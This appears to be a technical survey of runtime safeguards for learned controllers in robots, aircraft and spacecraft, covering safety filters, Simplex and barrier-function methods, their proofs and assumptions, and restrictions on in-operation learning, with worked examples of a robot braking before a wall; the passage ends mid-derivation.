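# Output constraints, learning restrictions and automatic safing as runtime safeguards for learned controllers

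## What the three safeguards are and where they act

A learned controller is software, usually a neural network, trained on data to steer a physical machine such as an aircraft, spacecraft, car or robot. Some learned controllers keep adjusting themselves while the machine works. Nobody can check in advance everything such software might do, so engineers add safeguards that act while it runs.

An output constraint is a rule outside the learned controller that limits the commands that reach the machine. A learning restriction limits whether, when, how fast or how far the controller may change its own parameters during operation. Safing is the automatic transition to a safe state after a monitor detects a problem. A safe state is one in which the machine can remain for a stated time at acceptable risk.

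### The control loop

When a small delivery robot drives towards a wall, its sensors measure the surroundings and the turning of its wheels. Software combines these measurements into a state estimate, here just the distance to the wall and the speed. The controller turns the estimate into a command, such as an acceleration. The actuators (motors and brakes) turn the command into force, the robot moves, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe this cycle in a survey of robots with learned components. They add that the robot's body and surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation, so a command can be out of date when it takes effect.

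In a learned controller, a network may map the state estimate to a command, produce the estimate from camera images, or do both at once. Which role it has matters because most safeguards need a state estimate of their own.

A safeguard has to act while the robot can still stop before the wall. If the brakes can slow the robot by at most *a* metres per second squared, it needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop from speed *v*, so at distance *d* it can avoid the wall only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. With *a* = 1, a robot two metres away can stop from any speed up to 2 m/s. Half a metre away the limit is 1 m/s, and if the robot arrives there at 2 m/s, it has not hit the wall yet but no command can prevent a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) also uses a car and a wall to distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set from which the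 machine can go on obeying the rule. This smaller set is called the recoverable set, and a safeguard has to act before the machine leaves it. It contains the states from which a simple, trusted backup controller, here full braking, can still keep every safety limit.

### Why checking in advance falls short

Aviation engineers normally verify software by tracing it back to requirements. Requirements for the aircraft lead to requirements for a system, then for a component, and then to code, and at each step the designer can explain why the lower level satisfies the one above. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft, describes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) how this tracing fails when software is trained. The lowest level is then a network with perhaps thousands of numerical weights, and no engineer can trace a weight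 to a requirement.

Testing also provides weaker evidence for neural networks. For ordinary software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have run, so that they can find untested branches. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree. One test case can therefore give 100% coverage, so the measure no longer distinguishes thorough testing from poor testing.

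Measuring coverage of the inputs instead is also difficult. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that data from cameras and laser scanners have so many dimensions that every input lies far from every other, so it is unclear what "covered" means. Existing methods also have trouble recognising an input unlike anything in the training data. For example, a robot that passed a test with ten thousand brick walls might not recognise that a glass wall is unfamiliar.

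The National Academies committee compares a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test on which 5% is considered excellent, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards require of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet figure counts errors on single images, while a robot sees the same wall in many images in a row, so one mistake need not cause a crash. But counting errors differently would not close a gap of more than seven orders of magnitude. Test driving or test flying cannot close it either, because a single aircraft with a failure rate of one in a billion hours would have to fly for about 114,000 years on average before it failed once.

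Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mathematically verified some neural network controllers, but judge that these systems are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee.

### Frozen controllers and controllers that learn in operation

The FAA separates "learned" systems, whose parameters stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, whose parameters keep changing. A learned controller is the same in service as it was in the test laboratory. Its maker may collect data from the field and train a better version, but each version goes through safety assurance before release. Gao and colleagues note that new observations still change a robot's next action, even when its parameters stay fixed.

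If a controller learns in operation, its first update replaces the version that was tested. Such learning can still be useful, because the robot may carry a heavier parcel than usual or its brakes may wear. But the FAA observes that nobody can qualify each successive version, so the safety argument has to cover the learning process itself. It also warns that such a system may adapt in ways that make it worse. This is why only controllers that learn in operation need learning restrictions at run time, while output constraints and safing apply to fixed controllers as well.

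Some robots store records or skills in memory and reuse them later, which changes their behaviour even though their weights are frozen. A restriction on parameter updates does not prevent this kind of change.

Regulators have so far kept to frozen systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's initial approvals will focus on models that do not change after deployment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept only models trained offline with supervised learning, and it will not accept any in the two most critical software classes. Learning restrictions are therefore still mostly a research topic in civil aviation.

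### Where each safeguard acts

The output constraint sits between the controller and the actuators. The simplest kind is a clamp. If the permitted accelerations run from −1 to 1, the clamp replaces a command *u* with max(−1, min(1, *u*)), so a command of 3 becomes 1 and a command of 0.5 passes unchanged. This protects the motors, but a steady command of 0.5 will still drive the robot into the wall.

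A safety filter is an output constraint that also uses the machine's current state and changes a command only as much as safety requires. The ideal filter described in *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) allows a command if the machine can still be kept safe from the next state, and otherwise replaces it with a command that leads to such a state.

Suppose the delivery robot is 2.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, with a maximum braking of 1 m/s² and a new command every tenth of a second. The learned controller commands full acceleration. After one cycle the robot would be about 2.30 metres from the wall at 2.1 m/s and would need 2.21 metres to stop, so the filter passes the command. If the controller repeats it, the next cycle would end 2.08 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 2.42 metres, so the filter overrides the command. Coasting would also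 leave too little room to stop, and the gentlest command that still lets the robot stop in time is braking at roughly 0.6 m/s².

The learning restriction acts on updates to the controller's parameters. A learning algorithm compares what happened with what should have happened, computes a correction to the parameters, and adds it to the old values. The restriction acts between the last two steps. It may block all updates while a sensor is faulty, permit them only when the robot is parked, cap the size of each correction, or hold the parameters within a range that engineers have tested.

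Output constraints and learning restrictions cannot replace each other. Even if a learning restriction keeps a controller's parameters well inside the tested range, the controller can still issue a bad command. An output constraint may keep the robot from hitting the wall while the controller learns steadily worse behavior, and the only outward sign will be that the constraint intervenes more often.

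Automatic safing sits above both output constraints and learning restrictions. A monitor tracks states, commands, inputs or learning signals, and when it trips, the learned controller loses all authority and the machine goes to a safe state. A ground robot usually stands still in a harmless place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it may circle over clear ground, and a spacecraft enters safe mode. A filter may return control a tenth of a second later, but safing typically lasts until a separate condition, such as an operator's inspection, allows release. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of safing latched.

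The monitor sits above the safety filter because the filter is only as good as its state estimate. If the robot's rangefinder sticks at five metres, the filter will compute a comfortable margin and approve every command until the robot crashes. A monitor outside the filter can catch the fault, because a distance reading that stays constant while the wheels turn is implausible. Hobbs and colleagues list checks of this kind, including testing whether incoming values are reasonable and watching for "heartbeat" signals, regular pulses whose absence shows that a component has stopped working.

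All three safeguards can also be too strict. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot that never moves is perfectly safe from collisions, and that early self-driving prototypes sometimes took the motorway exit because they could not find a merge they could prove safe. An intervention when there is no real danger is called a nuisance activation, and frequent ones make the machine less useful.

### Runtime assurance and its bargain

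Runtime assurance is the general name for using simpler, better-verified software to supervise an unverified controller and override it when needed. The Simplex architecture, which switches between an advanced controller and a trusted one, is its best-known ancestor. Engineers verify the small supervisor instead of trying to prove the large controller safe. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this verification does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when that controller changes. The main controller can also be a person, as on the F-16 fighter, where an automatic ground-collision avoidance system of this type supervises the pilot.

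The FAA has asked why the backup is not the primary system if it can guarantee safe behaviour. The delivery robot suggests the answer, since full braking keeps it off the wall but will never deliver a parcel. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental and requires the safe controller only to be simple, verified and able to maintain or recover safety, not to match the advanced controller's function. The learned controller keeps its capability but has only conditional authority over the machine.

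Two other FAA questions are harder to answer: whether designers built the supervisor's evaluation model correctly, and how much confidence to place in the backup's guarantee. A supervisor computes stopping distances from a model of the machine. If the pavement is wet and the real braking is half what the model assumes, the recoverable set shrinks and the supervisor acts too late. Sensing raises a similar problem. Most of the literature assumes that the supervisor has the true state, as Hsu and colleagues say of their own review. When a learned vision system estimates the state, the verified supervisor depends on an unverified component. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), still a draft, argues that a common certification pattern violates the conditions under which a safety case can rest on the supervisor alone, and that no one had stated those conditions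 precisely.

Learning restrictions still matter when a filter is in place. In theory the filter guarantees safety whatever the main controller learns, but in practice the guarantee holds only within the limits of the filter's model and sensing, and a controller that has learned badly will spend more time near those limits. Some designs also let learning update the model the filter relies on. Hobbs and colleagues present runtime assurance as a way to supplement, not replace, some confidence in the main controller. They advise against it where a simple controller would do, because a supervisor adds cost, introduces more parts that can fail and gives attackers a larger target.

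### What kinds of evidence can answer

A mathematical proof can show whether a machine could ever break the limit, provided the machine behaves as the model specifies and the sensors are as accurate as the proof assumes. It cannot show that these assumptions hold, for example that the pavement is dry. Simulation lets researchers run a learned controller through thousands of cases, including collisions no one would stage, and count violations with and without the safeguard, but errors in the simulator affect every count. Flight tests and robot trials include real delays, worn parts and noisy sensors. They show whether the safeguard works on that machine under the chosen conditions, but usually run for too few hours to provide evidence about rare failures.

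Operating records are needed to find out how often a safeguard acts in ordinary use and how often it acts without cause. A record from the F-16 system applies only in part to learned controllers, since pilots and neural networks make different mistakes. Accident investigations give no rates because they start from failures, but they can reconstruct how a safeguard came to be absent, disabled or mistaken. Standards and expert judgement indicate what the people who must approve a machine will accept. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for robustness testing, performance monitoring, control of the training data and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. Such a list may be a sound professional judgement about what evidence is sufficient, but it does not measure how well any safeguard works.

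## Mathematical guarantees for bounding commands

A fixed clamp checks only the command. Richer output constraints also use a prediction of where the command will take the machine. This lets engineers prove more about them, but each proof depends on the prediction. For example, a robot is 12 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most *a* = 5 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The learned controller keeps commanding an acceleration of +2 m/s². Commands change every 0.1 seconds and take effect without delay.

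### Clamps and rate limits

With general limits *L* and *U* in place of −1 and 1, the clamp turns the learned controller's command *c* into

*u* = max(*L*, min(*U*, *c*)).

With *U* at 2 m/s², the command of +2 passes unchanged, and the robot hits the wall 1.08 seconds later at 12.2 m/s.

A rate limit bounds the change from one command to the next: |*u*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁| ≤ *r*Δ*t*, where Δ*t* is the time step and *r* is the fastest permitted change. It protects gearboxes and passengers from jolts, but it can also make a more sophisticated safeguard fail. Suppose *r* is 10 m/s² per second, so going from an acceleration of +2 m/s² to full braking takes 0.7 seconds. A robot 10.99 metres from the wall at 10.2 m/s can still stop if it brakes fully at once. With the rate limit, it is only 3.9 metres from the wall when the brakes reach full force, and it is still moving at 9.15 m/s, which takes 8.4 metres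 to stop. Any filter that relies on the brakes therefore has to include the rate limit in its model.

A clamp is enough when the limited quantity follows the command without overshooting. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a clamp to limit an aircraft's load factor *N*, the acceleration the pilot feels, in multiples of gravity. The model is d*N*/d*t* = (*u* − *N*)/τ, where *u* is the command and τ is a time constant, so *N* always moves towards *u*. If *N* starts within the limits and the clamp keeps *u* within them, *N* stays within them too. In flight on the X-62A, a modified F-16, the measured load factor still overshot by fractions of a g, which the paper attributes to the actuators between the command and the aircraft.

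### Forward invariance

The load-factor argument is a simple case of the reasoning behind all the stronger guarantees. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if no motion that starts in the set ever leaves it. A set is control invariant if some controller that respects the actuator limits makes it forward invariant. The recoverable set is control invariant, but the set of all states outside the wall is not.

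For the robot, the recoverable set contains the states in which the margin *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, is not negative. Under full braking, *h* stays constant because both distances shrink at the same rate. The set of states with *h* ≥ 0 is therefore forward invariant under full braking.

To show that a set is invariant, meaning that motions starting inside never leave, it is enough to check its boundary, where *h* = 0. A continuous motion must cross the boundary to leave, so it stays in the set if *h* never decreases there. Hobbs and colleagues state this precisely as Nagumo's theorem, which also requires some smoothness of the model, the controller and *h*.

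### Discrete shields

When a machine has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find the largest safe set by elimination. Start with *W*₀, all the states that break no rule. Then repeat

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = the states in *W*ᵢ with at least one action that leads only to states in *W*ᵢ, whatever the environment does.

Each pass removes states or changes nothing, so with finitely many states the procedure must end. In each state of the final set *W*, a shield permits exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie in *W*. Every state in *W* has at least one such action, so a system that starts in *W* always has a permitted action and stays there.

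The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes this calculation as solving a game against the environment. The rules can also concern timing, for example that a second signal must rise within five steps of the first. A post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it, whereas a pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses.

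Suppose the robot can brake fully, coast or accelerate at 2 m/s². Ignoring rounding, the shield permits all three at first, but only braking after one step of acceleration. In practice, the designer has to sort distances and speeds into cells and round cautiously, so a shield with coarse cells also blocks some safe actions. With fine cells, the number of states grows quickly as quantities are added. If distance and speed each have 120 cells, there are 14,400 states, and six such quantities give about three trillion.

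Könighofer and colleagues report that large environments require long computations in advance and huge tables. One alternative is to analyse only the next few decisions while the machine runs, but the method they describe has no upper limit on its computing time, so it does not suit machines that cannot wait for an answer, such as a robot moving at 10 m/s. Where chance rules out certainty, a probabilistic shield blocks an action if its calculated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. This lets the designer trade safety against performance, but it does not guarantee that no violation will happen.

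### Switching to a backup controller

A Simplex filter chooses between the learned command *c* and the command *b*(*x*) of a backup controller. Let *F*(*x*, *c*) be the state that the model predicts after one step, and let *S* be a set of states that breaks no limit and is forward invariant under the backup. The rule is

*u* = *c* if *F*(*x*, *c*) is in *S*; otherwise *u* = *b*(*x*).

If the machine is in *S* and the filter accepts *c*, the next state is also in *S* because the filter has just checked it. If the filter rejects *c*, the backup keeps the machine in *S*. By induction, a machine that starts in *S* never leaves it, regardless of how the learned controller works.

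For the robot, *S* contains the states with *h* ≥ 0. After one step at +2 m/s², it would be 10.99 metres from the wall at 10.2 m/s and would need 10.40 metres to stop, so the filter accepts the command. After a second step, it would have 9.96 metres left and need 10.82, so the filter applies full braking. If the filter keeps braking, the robot stops 0.59 metres from the wall. If the filter instead returns control whenever a learned command passes the test, the robot brakes for 1.3 seconds down to 3.7 m/s, accelerates for one step and brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues call this switching chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators.

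Finding *S* is the hard part. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) observes that many papers assume a verified backup and a correct switch, and that without this verification Simplex loses all its safety guarantees. Proving that a backup works forever requires finding a set of reachable states that stops growing as the analysis continues. Approximation errors add up during the analysis and can prevent the software from finding such a set.

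### Control barrier functions

Simplex has only two commands to choose from. A control barrier function is a margin *h* that allows graded corrections. For a machine whose state changes as d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, the filter sends the permitted command *u* that is closest to *c* and satisfies

d*h*/d*t* = ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*),

where ∇*h* is the gradient of *h* and α is a positive number. (More generally, any increasing function that is zero at zero can replace α*h*.) The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. It then stays at or above *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which can approach zero but never cross it, so the set *h* ≥ 0 is forward invariant.

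The proof also needs some permitted command to satisfy the condition in every state of the set. For the robot, the distance falls at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*, and the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(α*h*/*v* − 1).

As long as *h* is not negative, the right-hand side is never below −*a*, so full braking always satisfies the inequality. *h* starts at 2 metres. With α = 1 per second, the highest permitted command is 5 × (0.2 − 1) = −4 m/s², and the robot brakes hard straight away. With α = 5 per second, the limit is 0 and the robot coasts.

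The condition is linear in *u*, so the filter only needs to solve a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step. Choosing *h* is harder. If the designer takes *h* = *d*, then *h* changes at rate −*v* whatever the command, so the condition cannot restrict the command. Extended versions of the theory cover such cases, but Hobbs and colleagues still call finding a large control-invariant set the key challenge of the method.

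### Predictive filters and simulated backups

A predictive filter needs no formula for the whole safe set. At each step it searches for a plan of *n* commands:

minimise ‖*u*₀ − *c*‖² subject to *x*ₖ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), every *x*ₖ in *C*, every *u*ₖ within the actuator limits, and *x*ₙ in *B*.

Here *C* contains the states that break no limit, and *B* is a smaller set in which a simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely. The filter sends *u*₀ and plans again at the next step. If it has a valid plan now, it will have one then too, because it can drop the first command of the old plan and add one from the simple controller at the end. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines under software control), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier trajectory planner that relies on the same condition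 on the final state.

For the robot, *B* can be the states at rest in front of the wall. The filter accepts the first +2 because the robot could accelerate for a step and still brake to a standstill. At the second step, the closest command that leaves a valid plan is about −2.1 m/s², much gentler than the full braking of Simplex. But the robot then has no margin left and must brake fully all the way to the wall. The plan must also be long enough. A ten-step plan covers one second, which is too short for the robot to stop from 10 m/s, so the search fails even though the robot is able to stop.

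Engineers can reduce the search to a single simulation by fixing the backup manoeuvre in advance. Let φ(*t*, *x*) be the state after *t* seconds of that manoeuvre from *x*. The implicit safe set is

*S* = all *x* for which φ(*t*, *x*) is in *C* for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T*, and φ(*T*, *x*) is in *B*.

If the backup works from *x*, it also works from every later state along its own path, since the remaining path is safe and ends in *B*, where the machine can stay. *S* is therefore forward invariant under the backup, although nobody has written down its boundary. The corresponding margin is

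*h*(*x*) = min{ *q*(φ(*T*, *x*)), the smallest *p*(φ(*t*, *x*)) for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T* },

where *p* measures the distance from breaking a limit and *q* measures how far inside *B* the final state lies. If *q* for a stopped robot is its distance from the wall, both terms equal the 2 metres left after full braking.

The final set *B* can contain states at rest or motions that a machine can repeat indefinitely, such as an aircraft's circles or, as Hobbs and colleagues mention, a set of safe orbits for a spacecraft. When an obstacle moves, the filter changes the inputs of the simulation, whereas an explicit safe set would need recalculating. However, a simulation checks only certain moments, so a turning aircraft might clip the corner of a forbidden zone between two checks. Finer time steps or a safety buffer address this. Longer simulations are also more sensitive to noise, so engineers prefer a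 large *B* that the machine can reach quickly.

A filter can use the implicit set as the *S* in a Simplex rule or as the margin in a barrier condition. The barrier version has to calculate how every point of the simulated path shifts when the present state changes. This takes a lot of computation for a machine with many state variables. It also requires a smooth backup controller, so designers often replace its hard clamp with a smooth curve such as the hyperbolic tangent.

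### Blended filters

Singletary and colleagues avoid those derivatives by mixing the two commands:

*u* = (1 − λ)*c* + λ*b*(*x*), with λ = exp(−β max(0, *h*)).

The number β sets how close to the boundary the backup takes over. Far inside the safe set, λ is almost zero and the learned controller has nearly full control. At the boundary, *h* = 0 and λ = 1, so the backup acts alone. Because the safe set is forward invariant under the backup, no motion can cross the boundary. The proof requires the model and both controllers to be continuous in the state, but does not require *h* to be differentiable everywhere. The designer can therefore combine several limits by taking the smallest of their margins.

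With β = 1 per metre and *h* = 2, λ is about 0.135, and the robot's command is 0.865 × 2 − 0.135 × 5 ≈ +1.05 m/s². The robot still accelerates towards the wall, but at less than the 2 m/s² the learned controller commanded.

| Filter | First command (m/s²) | Second command (m/s²) | Margin *h* after two steps (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp at 2 m/s² | +2 | +2 | −0.86 |
| Discrete shield or Simplex | +2 | −5 | 0.59 |
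| Barrier function, α = 1 | −4 | −4.1 | 1.63 |
| Barrier function, α = 5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.51 |
| Predictive filter | +2 | −2.1 | 0.00 |
| Blended filter, β = 1 | +1.05 | −1.2 | 0.02 |

The gentlest filters spend the margin fastest. That does no harm as long as the model is exact.

### What the proofs assume

The proof is valid, but it applies only if the robot can brake as hard as the model assumes. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, the Simplex filter still accepts the first command and rejects the second. The robot then starts braking 10.99 metres from the wall but needs 13.0 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4 m/s.

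The state estimate must also be accurate. If the rangefinder reads 0.6 metres too long, the error uses up the whole 0.59-metre margin that Simplex left, and the filter detects nothing unusual. The monitor is meant to catch larger errors, such as a stuck rangefinder.

Engineers can allow for moderate errors by adding a bounded disturbance *w* to the model and requiring safety for every value within the bound. Suppose the robot's acceleration is *u* + *w*, with *w* anywhere between −1 and +1 m/s². In the worst case the robot brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 12.5 metres to stop, so its starting position 12 metres from the wall is already outside the robust safe set. A filter designed this way would have had to slow the robot earlier. If the filter uses a barrier function, the barrier condition must hold for every possible *w*. Hobbs and colleagues show that when the set of disturbances is a polytope,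 a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, the filter needs to check only the corners. The proof does not guarantee safety if a disturbance exceeds its assumed bound.

Some designers use a probability distribution instead of a hard bound and accept a small chance δ of failure. Hsu and colleagues point out that a machine designed this way may fail even when every assumption is correct. They consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but warn that the rare events given little weight in a probabilistic assessment may be the ones that matter most in driving.

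The proofs for barrier functions and blended filters assume that the command changes continuously, so their guarantees can fail when commands are sent at intervals. With α = 20 and a new command every 0.1 seconds, the barrier condition lets the robot accelerate at 2 m/s² and then at 0.75 m/s². One step later, the robot has 9.97 metres left but needs 10.56 to stop, so a crash is certain. The blended filter also fails. Its third command is −4.87 m/s² when only full braking would prevent a collision, and the robot touches the wall at about 0.26 m/s. A shorter time step or a small buffer would prevent both crashes. Delay is more dangerous. If the Simplex filter's braking command takes effect one step late, the robot hits the wall at 2.9 m/s.

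A backup also has to remain available. A lane change, for example, no longer works as a backup if another car moves into the lane. Two limits can also conflict even when each has a valid backup, so a proof for each limit separately does not cover both together. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also to cross a forbidden boundary, it may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary.

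If a disturbance pushes the machine out of the safe set, the forward invariance guarantee no longer applies. Designers can choose a backup that tends to bring the machine back, and leave a buffer by starting the backup some distance before the true boundary. For the robot, only the buffer helps, because no command can make *h* nonnegative again once it is negative.

Finally, the software has to implement the formula used in the proof. In one example in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, the printed switching condition is reversed, so it activates the backup when the margin is large instead of small. The surrounding explanation and the later algorithms state it correctly. A designer who copied the printed condition into a controller would get the opposite of the intended behaviour, even though the proof is correct.

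### Are the filters too conservative?

In principle, safety filters need not cause the excessive nuisance activations that people commonly complain about. Hsu and colleagues state that the ideal filter, which uses the largest safe set, does not reduce performance. It blocks only commands that no safe controller could have used, so the best controller behind the filter does as well as the best safe controller without one. But the largest safe set is hard to compute, and Könighofer and colleagues note that no general algorithm can find the least restrictive filter for machines that combine continuous motion with discrete modes. Real filters use smaller sets, and the dispute is about how much performance they lose by doing so.

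Part of the loss comes from verification, because software that analyses a backup uses cautious approximations, which make the proven recoverable set smaller than the real one. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the proven set during operation. When the learned controller proposes a command that would leave the set, the backup takes over and the software examines the state that the command would have reached. If it can prove that the backup works from there, it adds that state, and all the states the backup would pass through, to the set. If it cannot, it looks for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set. The backup still intervenes the first time, but it may not have to when the same situation recurs. The method therefore suits a machine that repeats its task, such as the racing car they use as a test case, better than one that often faces new situations.

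In a simulation of a vehicle approaching a wall, Hobbs and colleagues found that their two barrier-function filters, though smoother, were slightly more conservative than their two Simplex filters, because the barrier condition starts to act before the vehicle reaches the boundary. A larger α reduces the difference but leaves less room for timing errors.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, make the more fundamental criticism that these filters usually check whether the backup would work now or one step from now, when they should check whether the learned controller can safely continue. In the wall example both checks give the same answer, because every further metre makes stopping harder. But an overtaking car may have no safe way to change lanes now and an easy one three seconds later.

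They compare three filters. Backup control barrier functions apply the barrier condition to a simulated backup. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the main controller followed by the backup, and switches to the backup if that combination is unsafe. A filter called gatekeeper tries many switching times. It looks for

*T*\* = the longest time up to *T*_H for which the main controller can act, with the backup taking over afterwards, without breaking a limit,

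and leaves the main controller in charge if *T*\* is greater than zero. Every state that model predictive shielding accepts, gatekeeper also accepts, since one step is among the switching times it tries. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for backup barrier functions, but only for states in the interior of the region where that filter leaves commands alone. On the edge of the region, gatekeeper may still intervene when the barrier function does not.

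Gatekeeper, model predictive shielding and backup barrier functions were tested in two simulated tasks, with five random starting conditions in each. In the first, a robot had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup was to hide in a side pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then reached its goal, with the main controller in charge for 87.5% of the steps. The main controller was in charge for 55.3% of the steps with model predictive shielding and 28.8% with backup barrier functions, and in both cases the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. In the second task, a car drove along a clear lane with a slower-moving hazard beside it. Gatekeeper never intervened, while the other two filters made unnecessary lane changes and left the main controller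 in charge for 67.5% and 60.8% of the time. Gatekeeper tries many switching times, but parallel computation cut its average computation time in the corridor task from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds, about the same as model predictive shielding.

These results show that the conservatism is real and that a different switching rule can remove much of it, at least in scenarios where waiting makes the backup easier. They do not show how often such scenarios occur. Each task had only five trials. Dimitra Panagou, one of the four authors, also helped develop gatekeeper. The main controllers were conventional, with known equations, so the filter could simulate them seconds ahead. A neural network that steers from camera images would be much harder to simulate, because the filter would have to predict the images too. In the corridor, the filter also had to predict the obstacle's motion for up to 22 seconds,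 ten under the main controller and twelve under the backup. If the obstacle changed speed, a filter with a shorter prediction might be safer.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three filters still depend on the model and on a good backup. A poor backup shrinks the recoverable set for each filter. They also acknowledge that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding if its search horizon is too short.

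In ordinary Simplex, engineers must prove the backup safe in advance, which rules out many capable controllers. In Black-Box Simplex, by Mehmood and colleagues, the backup may be a neural network or any other unverified program, because a checker tests its plans while the machine runs. At each step the backup proposes a sequence that starts with the learned controller's command and continues with the backup's own commands. The checker simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the machine stays within its limits throughout the sequence and afterwards while repeating the last command forever. If the checker accepts the sequence, it stores it and sends the first command. If it rejects the next proposal, or if none arrives in time, it sends the next command from the stored sequence.

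The first proposal has the robot accelerate for one step and then brake to a standstill, and the checker accepts it. Under the next proposal, the robot would accelerate once more and hit the wall, so the checker rejects it and the robot carries out the braking already stored from the first proposal. Even if the backup program crashed at that moment, the robot would stop.

The proof is again by induction. The machine starts with a permanently safe sequence, the checker replaces it only with another one, and the rest of a safe sequence is still safe after its first command. Neither controller has to be correct. By a second theorem, the learned controller keeps full control when its commands always leave a safe continuation, the backup always finds one, and the checker always recognises it. These conditions are demanding, so the architecture's guarantee of safety under its model is much stronger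 than its guarantee of few interventions.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that started on a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which they had adapted from pairs of aircraft to larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, with a required minimum of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet and so disturbed their direct routes much less. In the largest test, fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart as they crossed.

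That half-foot is enough only because the simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the checker predicted. For uncertain machines, the checker has to calculate every state that errors could lead to. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated ground robots with measurement or motion errors, and each check took about two milliseconds or less. The set of possible positions grew with time because a stored sequence does not correct for drift. The checker will therefore reject more plans as the machine's uncertainty increases, including plans that would have worked.

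## Mathematical guarantees for limiting what a controller learns in operation

Engineers also restrict what a controller may learn in operation, because output constraints do not stop it from learning badly. Most of the theory comes from adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust their own parameters. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had strong stability proofs for such controllers, but the proofs assumed machines that were simpler and less noisy than real ones. Most of the restrictions below are meant to keep controllers stable when those assumptions fail.

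### Why unrestricted learning drifts

Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe a small neural network that corrected the flight controls of a NASA F-15 research aircraft. Its weights *W* changed according to

d*W*/d*t* = −*G*(*ZB* + *L*|*Z*|*W*).

*B* is the network's input after a fixed transformation, and the network adds *WB* to the command. The learning signal *Z* combines the errors between desired and actual motion. *G* sets how fast the network learns, and *L* sets the strength of a restraint on learning, so learning is unrestricted when *L* = 0.

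If a single weight has *B* = 1, *G* = 2 and *L* = 0, and a constant sensor bias makes *Z* = −0.1 although the aircraft is flying correctly and there is nothing to learn, the weight grows by 0.2 a second and reaches 12 after a minute. This growth is called parameter drift. (The example keeps *Z* fixed for simplicity. In a real aircraft the growing weight would also change the motion, and usually *Z* with it.) *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains parameter drift as wind-up, in which the update rule adds up errors over time and a persistent disturbance can make the sum grow without limit.

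Noise that averages to zero can also cause drift. If the same noisy measurement enters both *Z* and *B*, their product contains the square of the noise, which is never negative and so does not average to zero.

Drift is also possible when the inputs vary too little. If a controller has two weights and both inputs always equal 1, only the sum of the weights affects the output. Weights of 1 and 0 work as well as weights of 101 and −100, so the data cannot correct a slow slide from one pair to the other. If the inputs later change to 1 and 0.9, the original weights give an output of 1 and the drifted weights give 11. To rule this out, theorists require persistent excitation:

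∫ *BB*ᵀ d*τ* ≥ *αI* over every interval of length *T*,

for some positive *α*, where *I* is the identity matrix. In words, the inputs must keep varying in every direction. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, note that this is hard to arrange in practice. Engineers may deliberately disturb the machine at the start of a run, but few people would want a delivery robot to keep swerving so that its weights stay accurate.

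The usual stability proof shows why a controller can track well while its weights drift. Suppose that a weight *W*\* would cancel the machine's unknown behaviour except for a small remainder *ε*, so that the tracking error *e* follows

d*e*/d*t* = −*ke* + (*W* − *W*\*)*B* + *ε*.

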